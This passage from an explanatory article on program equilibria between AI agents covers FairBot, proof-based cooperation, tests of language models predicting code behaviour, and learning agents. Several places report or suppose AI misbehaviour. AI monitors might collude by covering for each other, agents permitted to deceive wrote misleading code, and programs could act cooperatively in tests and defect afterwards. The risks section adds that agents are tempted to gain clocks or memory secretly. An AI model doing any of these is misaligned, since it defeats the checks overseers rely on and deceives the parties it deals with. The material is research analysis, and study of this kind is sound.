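Suppose the computer stops after 20 runs and the programs treat an unfinished simulation as a defection. With ε at 5%, each program would defect 36% of the time, although neither player intended it to.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) concerns whether programs of different designs can cooperate. FairBot and Oesterheld's simulating program can, at least in principle. If FairBot had a proof that the simulating program would cooperate, FairBot would cooperate too. The simulating program would then cooperate whether or not it copied FairBot, so Löb's theorem applies again. But the simulating program usually has to run FairBot's whole proof search, which may take far longer than its owner can allow.

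### When the code is too large or partly hidden

Duclaux and colleagues call the proof search finite but impractical. They prove separately what each of their programs would do, rather than running it. Their computer-checked proofs take up about 159,000 lines of code, most of it written by language models. The programs they study are only a few lines long, whereas a large language model has billions of numerical weights. An agent might have a complete copy of another agent's weights and still be unable to prove anything useful about how that agent will behave.

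Such an agent would have to rely on partial information, such as how the other agent behaved in tests. Duclaux and colleagues prove that partial information may be no better than none. Suppose each player can always replace a program with another that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move. The opponent then can't reward or punish the change, so every equilibrium without randomising has the same outcome as one in the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both players defect. Tests have this weakness if a program can tell them apart from the real interaction, because it can cooperate in the tests and defect afterwards.

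Information about an opponent's real behaviour can still help agents cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues gave eight programs varying amounts of information about their opponents. Except in narrow ranges at low levels, more information increased both the maximum cooperation possible in equilibrium and the amount that emerged when successful programs multiplied. With full information, every simulated population ended in full cooperation, although constant defection was also an equilibrium.

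*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies players who choose numerical parameters instead of code. Each player's parameters can affect both players' moves, and players who learn selfishly move towards cooperation instead of defection once this connection is strong enough. With the payoffs used here, Row loses one point by cooperating and gains three when Column cooperates. Adjusting her parameters towards cooperation therefore raises her expected score if Column's probability of cooperating rises by more than a third as much as hers.

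People may not want AI agents to cooperate in this way. Developers sometimes have one AI system check another, and the check fails if the two systems cover for each other. Duclaux and colleagues model such collusion as mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where each agent is tempted to report the other. In that setting, limiting what agents know about each other could be a safety measure.

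### Language models that read code

Language models can predict what a program will do without proving it, but they make mistakes. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and had them predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. A strategy that defected only in round 10 still counted as defecting, so the models had to detect plans to defect at the end.

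The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code contained no comments or revealing class names, and 84% of the time when all names were meaningless strings. Some models did much better when they reasoned before answering. Mistral Small got 40% right when it answered at once, worse than a coin toss, and 80% when it reasoned first. A tight limit on reasoning could therefore leave an agent unable to recognise a cooperative opponent. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

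Imperfect predictions can support cooperation. Suppose Row's model predicts Column's move correctly with probability a, and she cooperates only if it predicts cooperation. Column then averages 3a points if he submits a cooperative program and 4 − 3a if he submits one that defects, so he does better by cooperating if a is above two thirds. But Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test programs weren't written to fool a reader. If Row recognises cooperative programs 88% of the time, a defecting program disguised as a cooperative one earns more than a cooperative program if it fools her more than about 55% of the time.

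Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten matches, the programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and could read each other's code. Before writing a new program, an agent could study its opponent's previous one. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their own payoff, told some to avoid deception as well, and allowed others to deceive.

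The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead. But they didn't earn much more than their opponents. In a simulation of natural selection, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their own payoff displaced both the cooperative and the deceptive agents.

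The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The agents still adapted to their opponents between matches, but in the prisoner's dilemma their programs became simpler and more like tit-for-tat. Their later cooperation depended mainly on the opponent's past moves, as in an ordinary repeated game, so it isn't good evidence that language models can sustain a program equilibrium in a single round.

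### Four risks inferred from the theory

Four further risks follow from the results so far. All four are inferences, which the experiments described here didn't test.

One agent may gain more memory or access to a clock. If only one of two grim players can count to the end, cooperation lasts until the final round, but if both openly can, cooperation unravels. An agent whose opponent has a clock therefore has reason not to get one openly. But if it got one secretly, it could defect one round before its opponent and gain two points. This suggests that secret upgrades are tempting even when open ones would be self-defeating. A message that a project is about to close could also serve as a clock.

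Replacing a model with a new version could end cooperation even if the new version is just as cooperative. Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves would start to defect unless both players updated at the same moment. FairBot could search for a new proof, but if the new version's code were longer, the old search limit might be too low. Agents that had learned about each other through play might have to learn again, since successive models from one developer can behave very differently.

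Agents under pressure to compute less may drop threats they never use, just as Rubinstein's players drop idle punishment states. In games between programs, they may drop the check on the opponent. FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so a player who meets only FairBots can delete her proof search without being punished. In most of the populations that Duclaux and colleagues simulated, unconditional cooperators survived alongside FairBot because both earned the same. If searching for proofs lowered a program's payoff, unconditional cooperators would earn more than FairBot and spread, until defectors could exploit them. Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves would resist this better, because they would defect against a version that had dropped its check.

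Agents may also fail to agree on a shared code, as happens when business cards have different lengths or when different people write programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. Critch's theorem allows the programs to differ but assumes that they use the same proof system. Two developers who design cooperative agents without consulting each other could therefore end up with agents that defect.

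### Do agents that learn reach cooperation?

Agents might avoid some of these failures by learning about each other as they play. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that "reasonably reasoning" agents eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium, without special training. These agents update their beliefs about their opponents by the rules of probability and, after some period of learning, choose plans that are nearly the best replies to those beliefs.

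The proof makes several assumptions about the game and the agents:

- The game never ends, and players value later payoffs less than earlier ones.
- Every player sees all past moves.
- An agent's initial beliefs don't rule out anything that can actually happen.
- The payoffs meet a technical condition, which the prisoner's dilemma satisfies but rock-paper-scissors doesn't.

Kang applies the theorem to agents that keep a finite list of strategies their opponent might be using. Such an agent picks one strategy from the list at random, weighted by how likely each now seems, and plays the best reply to it. The list must include the opponent's true strategy, and the agent must learn to distinguish that strategy from any others on the list that call for different plans.

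Under these conditions, play almost certainly eventually stays close to some approximate equilibrium of the rest of the game. The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes.

Agents can reach an equilibrium without cooperating, since constant defection is also an equilibrium of the endless prisoner's dilemma. In Kang's experiments, two copies of the model Qwen 3.5-27B played at least 200 rounds, with a 75% chance of another round after each one from then on. The model either chose its moves directly, predicted the opponent's next move first, or used the planning method with a list of strategies. With all three methods, play in rounds 190–200 was always consistent with an equilibrium, but mutual defection counted as well as mutual cooperation.

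Kang then described a cooperative strategy in the prompt and told the agents to expect their opponent to follow it. The planning agents cooperated in 99.5% of the late rounds, and the others never did. When the agents also had to learn their payoffs from noisy observations, the planning agents' cooperation rate fell to 72.7%. Planning helped the agents follow a cooperative strategy they had been told about, but the experiments don't show that they would have found one without being told.

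The theorem offers only limited protection against the four risks. The prompt solved the problem of agreeing on a strategy in advance. The theorem assumes that each agent's way of learning and choosing is fixed from the start, so a new version of an agent may behave in ways that aren't on its opponent's list of possible strategies. Unused threats are also hard to learn about. Grim and constant cooperation look identical as long as both players cooperate, so an agent with both on its list may never find out which one it faces. Kang's result for planning agents assumes that such doubts disappear if they matter.

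The theorem also does not cover games with a known last round. If players in these games can use any strategy, every Nash equilibrium leads to defection in every round, so agents that came closer to equilibrium would cooperate less.
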